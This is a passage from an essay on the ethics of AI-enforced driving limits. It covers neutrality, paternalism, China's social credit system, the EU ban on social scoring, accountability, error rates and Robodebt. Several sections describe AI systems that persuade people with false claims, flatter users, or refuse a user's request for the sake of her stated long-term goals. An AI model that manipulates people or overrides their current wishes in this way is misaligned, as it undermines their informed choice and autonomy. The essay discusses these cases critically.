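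Perfectionists have a strong argument against liberal neutrality, the idea that the state should not favour any view of the good life. They point out that reasonable people disagree about justice as well as about the good life. Some residents think fairness requires an equal allowance for each car, and others an equal allowance for each person. If reasonable disagreement is enough to keep a view of the good life out of politics, it should also keep out both views of fairness, and the council could not set any allowance. Liberals who think the council may set one have to explain why it can act on a disputed view of fairness but not on a disputed view of the good life.

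Communitarians, who stress that people get their values from their communities, add that the state cannot be neutral between ways of life. Smith (1998), in *Law, limits of*, notes that they question the individualist assumptions that make the limits of law seem such a pressing problem. A resident cannot decide on her own to live in a city where children play in the street and neighbours talk outside their doors, because that life exists only if most people leave room for it. A council that builds for cars makes that life nearly impossible, while closing streets to traffic makes drivers' lives worse, so the council favours one way of life even if it refuses to judge between them.

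Liberals can reply that neutrality limits the reasons the state may act on, not the effects of its actions. They can add that people who disagree about allowances usually still agree that every resident counts equally, while people who disagree about the good life may share no starting point. This difference is real but probably one of degree. The perfectionists' argument seems strong enough to defend a council that builds public squares because they make life better. It gives less support to fining people who never visit them, because a square can thrive without everyone's presence, and a person who goes only to avoid a fine gains little from it.

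A bolder perfectionist could defend the fine by arguing that the moral view behind it is true. *Law, Liberty and Morality* treated the dispute as one about a society's accepted code, but *Enforcing Morality* (2013) points to an older and more philosophically interesting question, whether the state may use criminal law to enforce critical morality. This defense would not depend on how many residents agreed, but the perfectionist would still have to explain who decides which moral views are true and why others should accept that decision.

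### Fair principles instead of true ones

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that designers of AI should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair, rather than try to identify the true moral theory. Even if someone discovered that theory, she could not convince everyone of it by evidence and reasoning alone. Building it into a powerful system would impose it on people who reasonably disagreed, and could become a form of domination.

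One approach is to look for principles that people already share, each for their own reasons. Gabriel thinks human rights are the best candidate, since thinkers in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions have all defended them. But the rights with the widest support, such as freedom from violence, mostly prohibit actions. Rights to goods such as health care give a system more guidance on what to do, but they have less support.

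Another is Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their beliefs or their place in society. Suppose 10,000 of the city's car owners work nights and each has to drive 9,200 kilometres a year. If the council exempts them and keeps the total distance the same, the limit for the other 490,000 cars falls from 5,000 kilometres to about 4,914. Someone who did not know whether she would be a night nurse or a retired teacher would probably accept a loss of 86 kilometres to avoid the risk of a 2,100-euro bill.

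The third approach is to combine people's actual views, for example by voting. Arrow and others identified problems with aggregating views. But Gabriel thinks a vote can make principles binding in a way that good arguments cannot, because people have then endorsed them.

People disagree about fairness too, as Gabriel acknowledges. He cites Jobin and colleagues' survey of 84 documents on AI ethics, which found growing agreement on five principles, including "justice and fairness", but substantial disagreement about what the principles meant. Some people think fairness concerns only how a system treats the people it makes decisions about, while others think it also concerns who gains and who loses. In the city, the first group might want one limit for every car, while the second might want the exemption for night workers. The veil of ignorance supports the exemption, but a resident who thinks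 people should accept the consequences of living far from work may reject the thought experiment because it supports the exemption.

Gabriel's approach also starts from the belief that people are free and equal, which some moral traditions deny. He warns against tying AI too closely to present morality, because past societies accepted serious injustices. Correcting such errors requires someone to judge that a widely held view is wrong. Looking for fair principles therefore reduces the imposition of values but cannot eliminate it. It still has an advantage over building the designers' own morality into a system, because people who lose the argument about fairness have at least had their views considered.

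### What China's social credit system does

In 2014 the Chinese government published a plan for a "social credit system" meant to make people and companies more trustworthy. Much of the system consists of records of whether companies obey regulations, and officials and courts, rather than AI, draw up most of its blacklists. There is no single national score for citizens, though foreign accounts have often described the system as an AI that gives everyone one. People have also confused it with Sesame Credit, a commercial score from an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba.

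The measure that affects individuals most is the Chinese courts' list of people who have not complied with judgments against them, usually by failing to pay debts that the court thinks they could pay. People on the list cannot buy air tickets or seats on high-speed trains, stay in luxury hotels or send their children to expensive private schools. By the end of 2018 the authorities had blocked about 17.5 million purchases of air tickets, according to China's National Public Credit Information Centre, though one person could account for several of these.

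Some Chinese cities tried scoring residents. In Rongcheng, each adult started with 1,000 points, gained points by volunteering and lost them for offences such as breaking traffic rules. In 2020 the central government told local authorities to penalise people only where laws or regulations allowed it, and Rongcheng later made the scheme voluntary.

These measures rest on different grounds. The court list mainly protects creditors, so it can be defended under the harm principle, though the rule about schools also affects children who owe nothing. Rongcheng's points for volunteering promoted an idea of the good citizen. Raz might have accepted them as encouragement, but not as a condition of services that people need. Even with the exaggerations corrected, the system is not harmless, because a list meant to make debtors pay can also restrict people who criticise the powerful. In 2017 the investigative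 journalist Liu Hu found he could not buy a plane ticket because a court had put him on the list after a defamation case.

### What the European Union bans

Article 5 of the EU AI Act has prohibited social scoring since February 2025. The ban covers AI systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or on known or predicted personal characteristics, if the score leads to at least one of two results:

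- bad treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from;
- bad treatment that is unjustified, or out of proportion to the behaviour.

The EU AI Act's ban on social scoring binds companies as well as public authorities, with fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. According to the Act's preamble, social scoring can discriminate against people and exclude whole groups, and it may violate their dignity and the values of equality and justice. The preamble also says the ban should not affect lawful evaluations for a specific purpose.

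The city could probably charge the nurse 50 cents for each kilometre over her limit, because the charge is fairly mild and concerns driving, the same activity the data records. But it could not have an AI system use her driving record to refuse her child a nursery place. Much of the Chinese court list would fall outside the ban, because a list of unpaid judgments that clerks compile is not an AI system. The ban would cover a politeness score that kept rude bus passengers out of the public library.

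It is less clear whether the ban covers a fine for each rude remark, since such a fine may not involve evaluating anyone over time. If the ban did apply, judges would have to decide how serious an insult is to determine whether 20 euros was disproportionate, so the Act would not require them to be neutral about manners.

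## Paternalism, from reminders to penalties

The city might also limit driving for the drivers' own sake. Walking to the bakery is healthier than driving, so a council that charged residents for short car trips could claim that the charge benefits them. Paternalism means interfering with a person's choices without their consent, for their own good. AI enforcement makes paternalism more tempting, because a system that logs every trip also identifies who rarely walks.

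### When a penalty is paternalistic

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin gives a three-part definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002). One person acts paternalistically towards another if:

1. the act interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy;
2. the other person has not consented to it;
3. the only reason for it is a belief that it will improve the other person's welfare or promote their interests, values or good.

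Suppose two men each drive 800 metres to the same bakery every morning, and the system charges both of them one euro a trip, but for different reasons. The council charges the first man because his exhaust drifts into a school playground. That may be harsh, but it is not paternalistic, because the council is acting to protect the children. The second man drives an electric car, and the council charges him because his heart is weak and it wants him to walk, so his charge meets all three conditions for paternalism.

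The word "only" in the third condition is a problem because lawmakers usually have more than one reason for a law. In an earlier essay, also called *Paternalism*, Dworkin describes a Rhode Island Supreme Court decision upholding a law that made motorcyclists wear helmets. The court reasoned that injured riders might become a burden on the public, which Dworkin found very dubious. The city could likewise say that the second man's heart disease will cost the hospital money. Almost every bad habit burdens other people in some way, so if such burdens always counted, hardly any law would be paternalistic. A fair test is whether the council would still want the charge if the man paid his own medical bills.

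Council members may also vote the same way for different reasons. If 21 councillors vote for the charge, 12 may want healthier residents and 9 may want available parking spaces outside the shops. Grill (2018), in *Paternalism by and towards Groups*, considers applying the word "paternalistic" to a reason for interfering instead of to the law itself. Only the 12 would then have acted on a paternalistic reason. The council's instructions to its AI system may be easier to interpret than its members' motives. If it tells the system to maximise the minutes residents walk, it is aiming at their health.

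A paternalistic rule can also restrict one person to protect another. If the council forbids taxis to carry healthy passengers less than a kilometre, it restricts the drivers to protect their customers. Dworkin calls such cases "impure" paternalism and gives the example of a ban on making cigarettes. Cigarette makers harm other people, as polluting factories do, but smokers could avoid the harm by not smoking, while a factory's neighbours have no such choice.

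### Soft and hard paternalism

John Stuart Mill, whose harm principle rules out compelling people for their own good, discussed a man about to step onto a damaged bridge. A soft paternalist would hold the man back if there was no way to warn him, but only to find out whether he knew about the damage. If he knew and still wanted to cross, the soft paternalist would let him. A hard paternalist thinks it is sometimes right to stop him anyway.

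A measure can therefore be forceful and still count as soft paternalism. A city's hire bikes might stay locked on an icy morning until the rider confirms that she has read a warning. A soft paternalist can accept this lock because it opens as soon as she knows the risk. Only a hard paternalist can accept a lock that stays shut until a sensor detects a helmet. Reminders can also go beyond soft paternalism. A rider who has read the warning and made up her mind learns nothing from eight more copies of it, so sending them is an attempt to wear her down.

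Dworkin also distinguishes weak paternalists, who would correct only the means people choose, from strong paternalists, who would also correct their ends. A weak paternalist could require a helmet for a rider who wants above all to be safe but underestimates the danger. Only a strong paternalist could require one for a rider who would rather feel the wind in her hair. An AI system might know far more than this rider about accidents on her route, but it could not tell from accident figures that she is wrong to prefer the wind to safety.

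In his earlier essay, Dworkin finds two arguments in Mill against compelling people for their own good. The first is that people know their own circumstances best, so others who interfere will usually get it wrong. A system with access to a resident's heart rate and movements might weaken this argument. The second is that choosing for oneself is valuable whatever one chooses, and that compelling an adult for his own good denies that he is an independent person. Joel Feinberg's opposition to hard paternalism also rests on personal sovereignty, according to *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*. On this view, the man with the weak heart could object to the one-euro charge even if the system's prediction about his heart was perfect.

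Some philosophers still defend compulsion, as Sarah Conly does in *Against Autonomy* (2012). Dworkin defends it by comparing it to insurance. People know they are sometimes ignorant, impulsive or weak-willed, so it can be rational for them to let elected representatives protect them in limited ways. He admits that this is close to signing a blank cheque, and that such a power needs careful limits. The argument is persuasive for helmets, which barely inconvenience a rider and may save her life. It is much weaker for trips to the bakery, because a missed walk does little damage and the man can start walking tomorrow.

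### A majority that votes to restrain itself

Some rules that look paternalistic are ways for people to get what they already want. Dworkin's example is a law limiting the working week to 40 hours. All the employees in a trade may prefer shorter hours but, like the players in the public-goods game, need a rule to prevent free-riding. He thinks voters can also bind themselves, just as a person can ask a friend to ignore his later pleas. They might tell their representatives to raise taxes to halt inflation, knowing that they will resent the smaller pay cheques.

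A rule usually binds some people who do not want it. Suppose a city votes by 300,000 to 200,000 to charge five euros for every car trip under one kilometre, purely to protect drivers' health. Many supporters want help breaking a habit, but the 200,000 opponents also have to pay the charge, though they did not ask for help.

According to Grill's *Liberalism, Altruism and Group Consent* (2009), Dworkin, Feinberg and Richard Arneson all thought that a rule imposed on a whole group was not paternalistic if its purpose was to benefit the majority who consented to it. Dworkin applied this to adding fluoride to drinking water. The water company cannot supply fluoride to only some taps, so the minority drinks it as a side effect of the majority protecting its own teeth.

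Grill finds this too quick. A rule's purpose may show whether lawmakers deserve praise, but it does not settle whether the rule is justified. He thinks lawmakers should ask how much weight each group's wishes deserve, which they cannot do if they treat the rule as serving only one group. Above all, whatever the rule is called, people who were outvoted lose options against their will.

Grill also asks why people consent. Of the 300,000 supporters, perhaps 180,000 drive short distances and want to stop. The other 120,000 might rarely make such trips and have voted for the charge because they think their neighbours should walk more. They would then be joining the council in interfering with other people for those people's own good. In that case, 60 per cent of voters support the charge, but only 36 per cent are binding themselves.

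It is hard to say how such altruists should count. Grill describes a group of 24 people considering a ban on gambling. Twenty are addicts who want the ban for their own sake, two hardly gamble and support it for the addicts' sake, and two love gambling and oppose it. If a ban needs self-interested consent from 70 per cent, it passes with 83 per cent. If five more people join who hardly gamble and support the ban for the addicts' sake, self-interested consent falls to 69 per cent and the ban fails, although nobody new opposes it. Grill concludes that a sound rule must consider people's motives and what they stand to gain or lose, as well as their numbers.

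Calling the goal "collective" therefore does not answer the objection that the health rule is paternalistic. That objection does not apply to the city's emissions target, which protects other people from each driver's exhaust. AI makes the health rule harder to defend because a system that recognises every car can limit the charge to residents who sign up, unlike a water company, which supplies every home with the same water. To charge everyone else, the council needs a further reason, such as evidence that people find it easier to walk when their neighbours do too. Without some such benefit to others, it is penalising the outvoted residents for their own good.

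### Choice engines that leave an exit

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler argued that governments could improve people's choices without compelling them. A "nudge" changes how options appear without removing any of them or making them more expensive. In their best-known example, employers enrol employees in a pension plan automatically and let them opt out.

Sunstein (2024), in *Brave New World?*, proposes AI-powered "choice engines", which recommend what to choose based on what a person tells them about herself and her preferences. They could help with "present bias", people's tendency to give too much weight to immediate costs. For example, a buyer may reject a car that costs 800 dollars more, even though it would save her 8,000 dollars in fuel over ten years. An engine could rank her options "Good, Better, and Best", and she would be free to ignore the ranking.

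These engines can be more or less paternalistic. One that only lists suitable pension plans is not paternalistic in Sunstein's scheme. A moderately paternalistic engine puts obstacles such as warnings and extra clicks in the way of bad plans. A highly paternalistic one forbids every plan except the one it judges best, or makes the others extremely hard to choose. Enough small obstacles can amount to a ban. If the city's travel app put the driving route behind twelve screens, drivers would still have the right to choose it, but few would find it.

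Sunstein argues for personalised advice because giving everyone the same advice has had mixed results. Calorie labels seem to affect people without self-control problems more than people with them. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks show a similar pattern, and people in a large sample would have paid about a dollar on average to avoid seeing them. Reports on home energy use save people money on average, but some people would pay not to receive them. The effects of steering can also wear off, as they did when Montero-Porras and colleagues set a low default amount for people to take from a shared resource.

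A measure can therefore change behaviour in the intended direction and still leave people worse off overall. Imagine that a warning stops 60 sales of a sugary drink to healthy people, who each lose 50 cents' worth of enjoyment, and 10 sales to people at risk, who each gain 2 euros' worth of health. Sales fall by 70 drinks, as intended, but the healthy people lose 30 euros' worth of enjoyment in total, while the people at risk gain only 20 euros' worth of health.

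A choice engine could warn only the people at risk, but it would have to know who they are, which in the city means keeping records of residents' weaknesses. Sunstein warns that self-interested companies might use such engines to exploit people's biases, and that the engines might have biases of their own. He wants legal safeguards against deception and manipulation. *The autonomous choice architect* (2022) adds that automation hides the people who design this kind of steering, although they remain responsible for it.

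Sunstein would also let engines nudge or even require consumers to take account of harm to others. That is not paternalism, and an engine should not present it as advice. If the city's app labels the train "Best For You" partly because it emits less carbon dioxide, the label is untrue. The app could show separate rankings for the traveller and the climate.

Sunstein (2026), in *Liberal AI*, restates his defence in liberal terms, arguing that choice engines can preserve autonomy and respect dignity while correcting people's biases. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* replies that the engine's "greatest danger is that it works". A resident who has taken the top recommendation for ten years, and been satisfied each time, is free to leave, but she may have had so little practice in judging for herself that she no longer knows how to choose without the engine.

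### The Green Leviathan

Coeckelbergh (2020), in *AI for climate*, accepts that nudging preserves freedom of choice but thinks it fails to respect people's autonomy and rationality, because it influences them subconsciously instead of giving them reasons. He calls climate nudging a form of paternalism. By Dworkin's definition, however, a nudge is paternalistic only if it aims at the good of the person nudged, and most climate nudges aim at the good of others. His objection still applies, since people can resent being manipulated whoever benefits from it.

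Not every nudge is manipulative, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes manipulation as distorting how people reach decisions, for example by deceiving them or playing on their emotions. Defenders of nudging reject methods that would fail if anyone advocated them openly, such as subliminal messages. The council could announce that its travel app lists the train first, and the list would probably still work. It would be harder for the council to announce that the app waited until a driver was tired and anxious before showing her pictures of flooded houses.

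Coeckelbergh contrasts nudging with open coercion by a "Green Leviathan", in which AI assists the government or replaces it. It would gather data on the whole planet, use it to make policy, and regulate countries and individuals. Its defenders would argue, as Hobbes did, that people must give up freedom to escape something worse. Coeckelbergh thinks this is a false choice between authoritarian world government and doing nothing. Some European states already restrict people to protect the climate while leaving them considerable freedom. But he admits that deciding how much freedom is enough is very difficult, and that countries acting alone cannot stop others from free-riding. This middle way therefore suits the city, which can regulate its own drivers, better than the planet.

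Coeckelbergh's book *Green Leviathan or the Poetics of Political Liberty* (2021) proposes a positive and relational conception of freedom, concerned with the conditions in which people and other living things can flourish. On this conception, a night bus would make the nurse freer, because she could get to work without a car, and cleaner air would make an asthmatic child freer. On the more familiar negative conception, people are free when nobody interferes with them, so every driving limit makes them less free. Coeckelbergh wants AI to help people form a more inclusive political community, not to rule them.

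Coeckelbergh's idea helps explain why a city that builds bus routes before it limits driving treats people better than one that only fines them. But it doesn't establish who may decide which conditions help people flourish. Rousseau thought that compelling someone to follow the general will could make him free. An enforcer could abuse Coeckelbergh's idea in the same way, by telling the nurse that losing her car had liberated her.

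### An AI that argues its case

Arguments seem to avoid the objection to nudging because they appeal to a person's reason. Dworkin notes that giving people information and good arguments normally counts as an alternative to paternalism. But an AI may be able to argue so effectively that the difference between arguing and nudging matters less.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and were paid to prepare. They moved participants' ratings 8.3 points more than a chat on a neutral topic did, and AI systems moved them 4.6 points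 further than the debaters did.

The AI's advantage seems to come from speed and volume. It answered in under a second with nearly 300 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Coaching helped 43 of the debaters only a little. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its conversations contained about 12 checkable claims instead of 37.

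These results are worrying because people appeared largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants felt lied to. False claims were also associated with about as much persuasion as true ones. If the city's system filled a conversation with dubious claims about the night bus, the nurse could agree to give up her car without being forced or nudged and still not have made a well-informed choice.

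The AI could also influence what people did. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a one-pound bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral chat, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The charity experiment also had no detectable effect on a new decision about donating four and a half months later. Participants in these paid studies had agreed to long conversations with strangers, whereas busy drivers might close the chat. One conversation is therefore unlikely to permanently change opinion in a city. But an enforcer that spoke to drivers every week could renew the effect each time, and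 a shift of a few points just before a close referendum could change the result.

Persuasion of this kind also complicates Dworkin's second condition. If the system talks the man with the weak heart into accepting the bakery charge, he has consented, so the charge no longer counts as paternalistic, even though the council got his consent by wearing down his objections. The council would do better to let him hear the other side and decide a week later, and to limit how much the system can write. In the experiment, that limit removed the AI's advantage over debaters, but the AI was still persuasive.

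### Short-term wishes and long-term flourishing

A person's own goals can also conflict. A resident might tell the city's travel assistant in January that she wants to walk more, then ask it for a taxi on a wet morning in March. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue that AI should support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. They note that systems trained to satisfy people's preferences may flatter users or keep them talking when something else would be better for them. They suggest that models should sometimes resist short-term preferences that conflict with a user's stated long-term goals.

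The distinction between "consented guidance" and "technocratic imposition" is meant to avoid paternalism. In consented guidance, a user authorises the system to help her act on her own deeper goals. In technocratic imposition, someone else defines or enforces those goals for her. The assistant may therefore remind the resident of what she said in January. If it merely inferred from her health records that she ought to want to walk, it would be imposing a goal on her.

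The distinction is less clear when the system does more than remind her. Suppose in January she also told it to refuse taxis for trips under a kilometre, and in March she insists on taking one. Refusing respects the plan she made calmly, but she may have a sprained ankle or have changed her mind. Laukkonen and colleagues ask when an AI may constrain a user for the sake of her long-term flourishing, and who has the standing to define it, but they leave both questions open. An assistant can reduce the problem by asking why she wants the taxi and accepting her answer.

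They also want people to be able to choose between a system that simply follows instructions and one that supports their longer-term development. A travel assistant can offer that choice, because a resident who finds it bossy can switch to another. The city's enforcer can't let people choose in this way, at least for a limit on emissions, because the drivers who pollute most would have the most reason to pick a lenient system. Guidance that people have consented to is therefore a good model for reminders to walk, but it gives the council no basis for fining someone who never asked to be guided.

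## What changes when a machine replaces human enforcers

Even if the council has good reason to penalise excess driving and the nurse agrees, she may object when a machine replaces the traffic officers. She may find that no particular person is accusing her, that nobody can let her off when she has a good excuse, and that she can no longer break the rule even if it is a bad one.

### Whether an AI can hold anyone to account

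Stephen Darwall denied that a financial expert has the standing to demand obedience. He bases authority on the claims that people make on one another. *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority* (Star and Delmas, 2011) explains his view with the case of a man who steps on your foot. You can demand that he move because he is violating your right. A bystander can demand it too, as "a representative of the moral community", whose members hold one another to a rule against stepping on feet. Neither of you gets this standing from knowing more than he does, or from the good results of his obeying.

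On Darwall's account, someone with the authority to make a demand may also hold people responsible for ignoring it, for instance by blaming them. Making a demand presupposes that both sides are free and rational agents who can make claims on each other. If an officer tells the nurse that she drives too much, the nurse can answer that the officer's own car is out every night. An AI system has no driving allowance, so the nurse cannot hold it to the rule it applies to her.

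Darwall's account does not limit standing to human beings. An AI system might belong to the moral community if it were a free and rational agent and others could hold it to duties of its own. But nobody has shown that any existing system qualifies, and a record of accurate predictions would not show it, because Darwall denies that standing follows from knowledge. For now, it seems safer to assume that an AI system can only pass on demands that people make.

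An AI system that lacks the standing to make a demand can often still pass one on. A printed penalty notice has no standing either, and the nurse owes the money because the council demands it. The same is true when an AI system serves as the council's instrument. The case is harder when the council delegates decisions to the system. Suppose the system lowers the nurse's limit to 4,700 kilometres in October, for reasons that no councillor has considered. The council could say it demands that residents keep to whatever limit the system sets. But people who make a demand should be ready to hear an answer to it. If no official can consider the nurse's answer and withdraw the demand, the council is hardly holding her to account when it lets a machine take her money.

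Philosophers dispute whether authority depends on standing. Star and Delmas side with Joseph Raz against what they consider Darwall's strongest criticism. On Raz's account, a system could have authority by helping people act on the reasons they already have. Compulsion can also be justified without any demand. Raz gives the example of someone who knocks out people with dangerous diseases and locks them up to protect the public. He has no authority over them, but he may be right to do it.

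A locked ignition resembles Raz's example because it gives the nurse no order and doesn't blame her for anything. The objection about standing therefore applies more to notices and fines than to locks. But defending the lock on these grounds treats drivers like carriers of a disease, whom others must contain because asking them to behave differently would not help. Drivers can understand a request and act on it, even if few have done so yet.

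### Who answers for a mistake

If an officer fines the wrong person, the victim can complain and the officer's superiors can discipline her. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI systems are not at present legal persons with rights and duties. The paper discusses a proposal to impose legal duties directly on AI systems, but notes that legal concepts such as intent may not suit machines. Even with such duties, a court could not collect damages from a system that owns nothing.

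Some person or organisation therefore has to answer for the system, but it may be unclear which. Suppose the council supplied faulty data, the company trained the system on it, an engineer chose how much evidence was enough for a fine, and an official signed the contract after reading a two-page summary. If the system then wrongly fines the nurse, each of them can blame another. Human enforcement can also spread blame, for example when an officer acts on bad training or a quota for fines, but at least the officer who issued the fine has to explain it. The council could make responsibility for the system clear by naming an official who answers for every automated penalty as if she had imposed it herself.

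### How a small error rate punishes thousands

The system may make far more mistakes than its accuracy suggests. Suppose the city extends it to a rule that applies to all one million residents, such as a ban on dumping rubbish. In a year, 2 per cent of residents break the rule. The system detects 99 per cent of them and wrongly accuses 1 per cent of the residents who did not break it.

| | Residents | Penalised |
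|---|---|---|
| Broke the rule | 20,000 | 19,800 |
| Kept the rule | 980,000 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 29,600 |

A third of the penalties fall on innocent people, although the system classifies 99 per cent of residents correctly. Residents who keep the rule outnumber those who break it by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many wrongful penalties.

The share of penalties that fall on innocent people rises if the system deters offenders. If fear of detection reduces the number of offenders from 20,000 to 2,000, the system penalises 1,980 of them and 9,980 innocent people, who then receive 83 per cent of the penalties. A system that deters people well must therefore keep getting more accurate to remain as fair as it was at the start. Reducing false alarms lowers the share considerably. With 20,000 offenders and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, the system would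 penalise 980 innocent people, less than 5 per cent of all those penalised.

Human officers also make mistakes. If they had the same error rates but could check only one resident in twenty, they would penalise 990 offenders and 490 innocent people. The share of penalised people who are innocent would be the same as under the system, but the system would wrongly penalise twenty times as many people because it checks everyone.

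Officials could review each case before the system imposes a penalty. At 15 minutes a case, 29,600 cases would take 7,400 hours, or about a year's work for five people. Suppose the officials clear 90 per cent of the innocent and 5 per cent of the guilty. That leaves 980 wrongful penalties and 18,810 correct ones. The review would prevent nearly 9,000 wrongful penalties a year, but it would prevent none if the officials simply approved whatever the system recommended.

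These figures don't measure how the false alarms are distributed among residents. If all 9,800 fell on 50,000 residents who work irregular hours, about one in five of them would receive a wrongful penalty each year, and most other residents would be unaware of the problem.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which the government introduced in 2015 to recover welfare overpayments, made errors of this concentrated kind. The scheme averaged people's income over the year. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an expert who reported to the Royal Commission, the public inquiry into the scheme, explained that this method was particularly likely to misjudge students because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

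*Accountability and justice*, a report calling for an inquiry into Australia's Robodebt scheme, estimated that the scheme raised 1.73 billion Australian dollars in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly 4,000 dollars each. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost 752 million dollars, often through private debt collectors. The total number of victims is uncertain, and *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a statement by the Prime Minister whose government set up the inquiry, puts it at more than 500,000.

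According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023), the scheme had faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. The government did not stop raising debts based solely on averaged income until November 2019. In 2020 it settled a class action and cancelled every debt based wholly or partly on averaged income. Prime Minister Scott Morrison apologised that June.

The Robodebt Royal Commission found that the Robodebt scheme produced inaccurate results and did not comply with the Social Security Act, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024). The commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in barnoldlaw, *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023).

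Robodebt had provisions for exceptions, but they worked badly. A marker on some people's files was supposed to exclude them from the scheme or get them extra help. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* explains that officials used these markers inconsistently and that the markers often lapsed. Some people who received letters about supposed debts could not respond because of disability or distress. The report recommended that markers never expire automatically and that staff speak to the person concerned before removing one. It also recommended that the agency consult front-line staff when designing new programmes and offer more help in person.

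Robodebt's method was simple arithmetic, so the scheme is poor evidence about what an AI system could do. A modern system might read payslips fortnight by fortnight and calculate each debt correctly. But better software would not have made the government heed the tribunals, which repeatedly ruled against income averaging in individual cases while the scheme continued. Holmes wrote in her preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), that she had expected to uncover how such an unreliable method came into use, but was startled by how many other ways the scheme had failed the public.

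The scheme also shows how long it can take for anyone to answer for an automated error. In a sealed chapter, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended referring individuals for civil and criminal prosecution, more than six years after public criticism began. The software made it easy to send hundreds of thousands of demands, but people chose the method and kept using it.

### Laws written for partial enforcement

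Even a system that made no factual mistakes could make the law harsher. Legislators often write broad rules because they expect officers to ignore trivial breaches. For example, a ban on stopping outside a station is meant to keep the road clear, and an officer would normally not fine a driver who pauses for ten seconds to let out a passenger on crutches. A camera that enforced the ban without exception would fine that driver, making the law stricter in practice than legislators intended.

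The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain argues in *Tethered Appliances, Software as Service, and Perfect Enforcement* (2008) that once a law costs little to enforce, it can reach people whom the cost of enforcement used to protect. He discusses devices that their makers can alter remotely after selling them. In 2006 a Texas court ordered the satellite television company EchoStar to disable the recording function in millions of boxes, most of them already in customers' homes, because the boxes infringed another company's patents. Zittrain notes that an appeal had held up the order. Patent law had long allowed courts to have infringing goods destroyed, but nobody had gone from house to house seizing them.

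Perfect enforcement also forces people to comply with mistakes. The American government once sponsored a service to help Iranians get around their government's internet censorship. The service blocked pornography by rejecting any web address that contained the word "ass", so it also blocked the site of the US embassies.

Imperfect enforcement also lets people decide that they don't mind a breach. Zittrain cites the legal scholar Tim Wu's idea of "tolerated uses", such as video clips that infringe a film company's copyright but also advertise its film. The company can leave the clips alone without having to approve them. In the city, residents might put up with a neighbour who parks across the pavement while his wife is dying. A system that fined him automatically would take that decision away from them.

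The law can benefit when people expect less mercy than it gives. Meir Dan-Cohen, whom Zittrain also cites, distinguishes the rules that tell people how to behave from those that tell judges what to do when people misbehave. A law can threaten a severe penalty, and a judge can quietly reduce it for someone who acted under duress. If an AI system published every ground for leniency and applied it automatically, people would soon learn which excuse to give. But a driver who does not know that leniency is available may never ask for it.

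A simple way to solve part of this problem is to reduce penalties as detection improves. If a system catches every breach where officers caught one in twenty, the council can cut a 100-euro fine to 5 euros and deter people equally well. This is arguably fairer, because everyone who breaks the rule pays a small fine instead of an unlucky few paying a large one. But the council would have a financial reason to keep the higher fine, because 20,000 breaches a year would raise 2 million euros at 100 euros each and only 100,000 euros at 5 euros each. Lower fines would also not fix rules that are too broad. The driver with the passenger on crutches would pay less, but he should not have to pay at all. The council would need to rewrite its rules as well as its penalties before it switched the system on.

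### When nobody can break the law

*Should We Make Crime Impossible?* (Rich, 2013) uses the term "impossibility structures" for government measures meant to make a type of crime effectively impossible. The United States tried one in the 1970s, when regulators briefly required that new cars not start unless the driver wore a seatbelt. People complained of "Big Brotherism", and Congress barred regulators from requiring the device. People might well react the same way to the city's ignition lock.

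Breaking a law sometimes does more good than harm. Rich mentions a captain who shelters from a storm in a port under embargo. Normally prosecutors would not charge him, or a court would accept that he had no reasonable choice. An ignition lock could include an emergency button for trips to hospital, but then anyone could press it. The council could let people press the button freely and ask them to justify it afterwards, which would bring back human judgement and make the lock more like a fine.

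Some people break a law to show that it is unjust. Mildred and Richard Loving challenged their convictions for marrying across racial lines, and the US Supreme Court struck down Virginia's ban on such marriages in 1967. In 2003 it struck down Texas's ban on gay sex after two men challenged their convictions. Rich argues that nobody could have brought such cases if the states could have made these acts impossible. Stanford CIS (2010) attributes a similar worry to the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig and illustrates it with Rosa Parks, who could not have defied segregation if the bus had physically kept her from the front. In the city, night-shift nurses could openly exceed their limit, refuse to pay and explain themselves to a court and the newspapers. If their cars would not start, they could not break the rule, and there would be no trial to report.

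People may also not notice what they have lost. Criminal trials are public, so anyone can see what the law does to people. Rich points out that when a device removes an option, people may not know that the government is responsible, so they may not complain, and the law may stop keeping up with their values. Szilagyi (2026), in *The Rule of Law After Artificial Intelligence*, similarly argues that law develops as people create and contest it, and that machine learning threatens to reduce its interpretation to administration.

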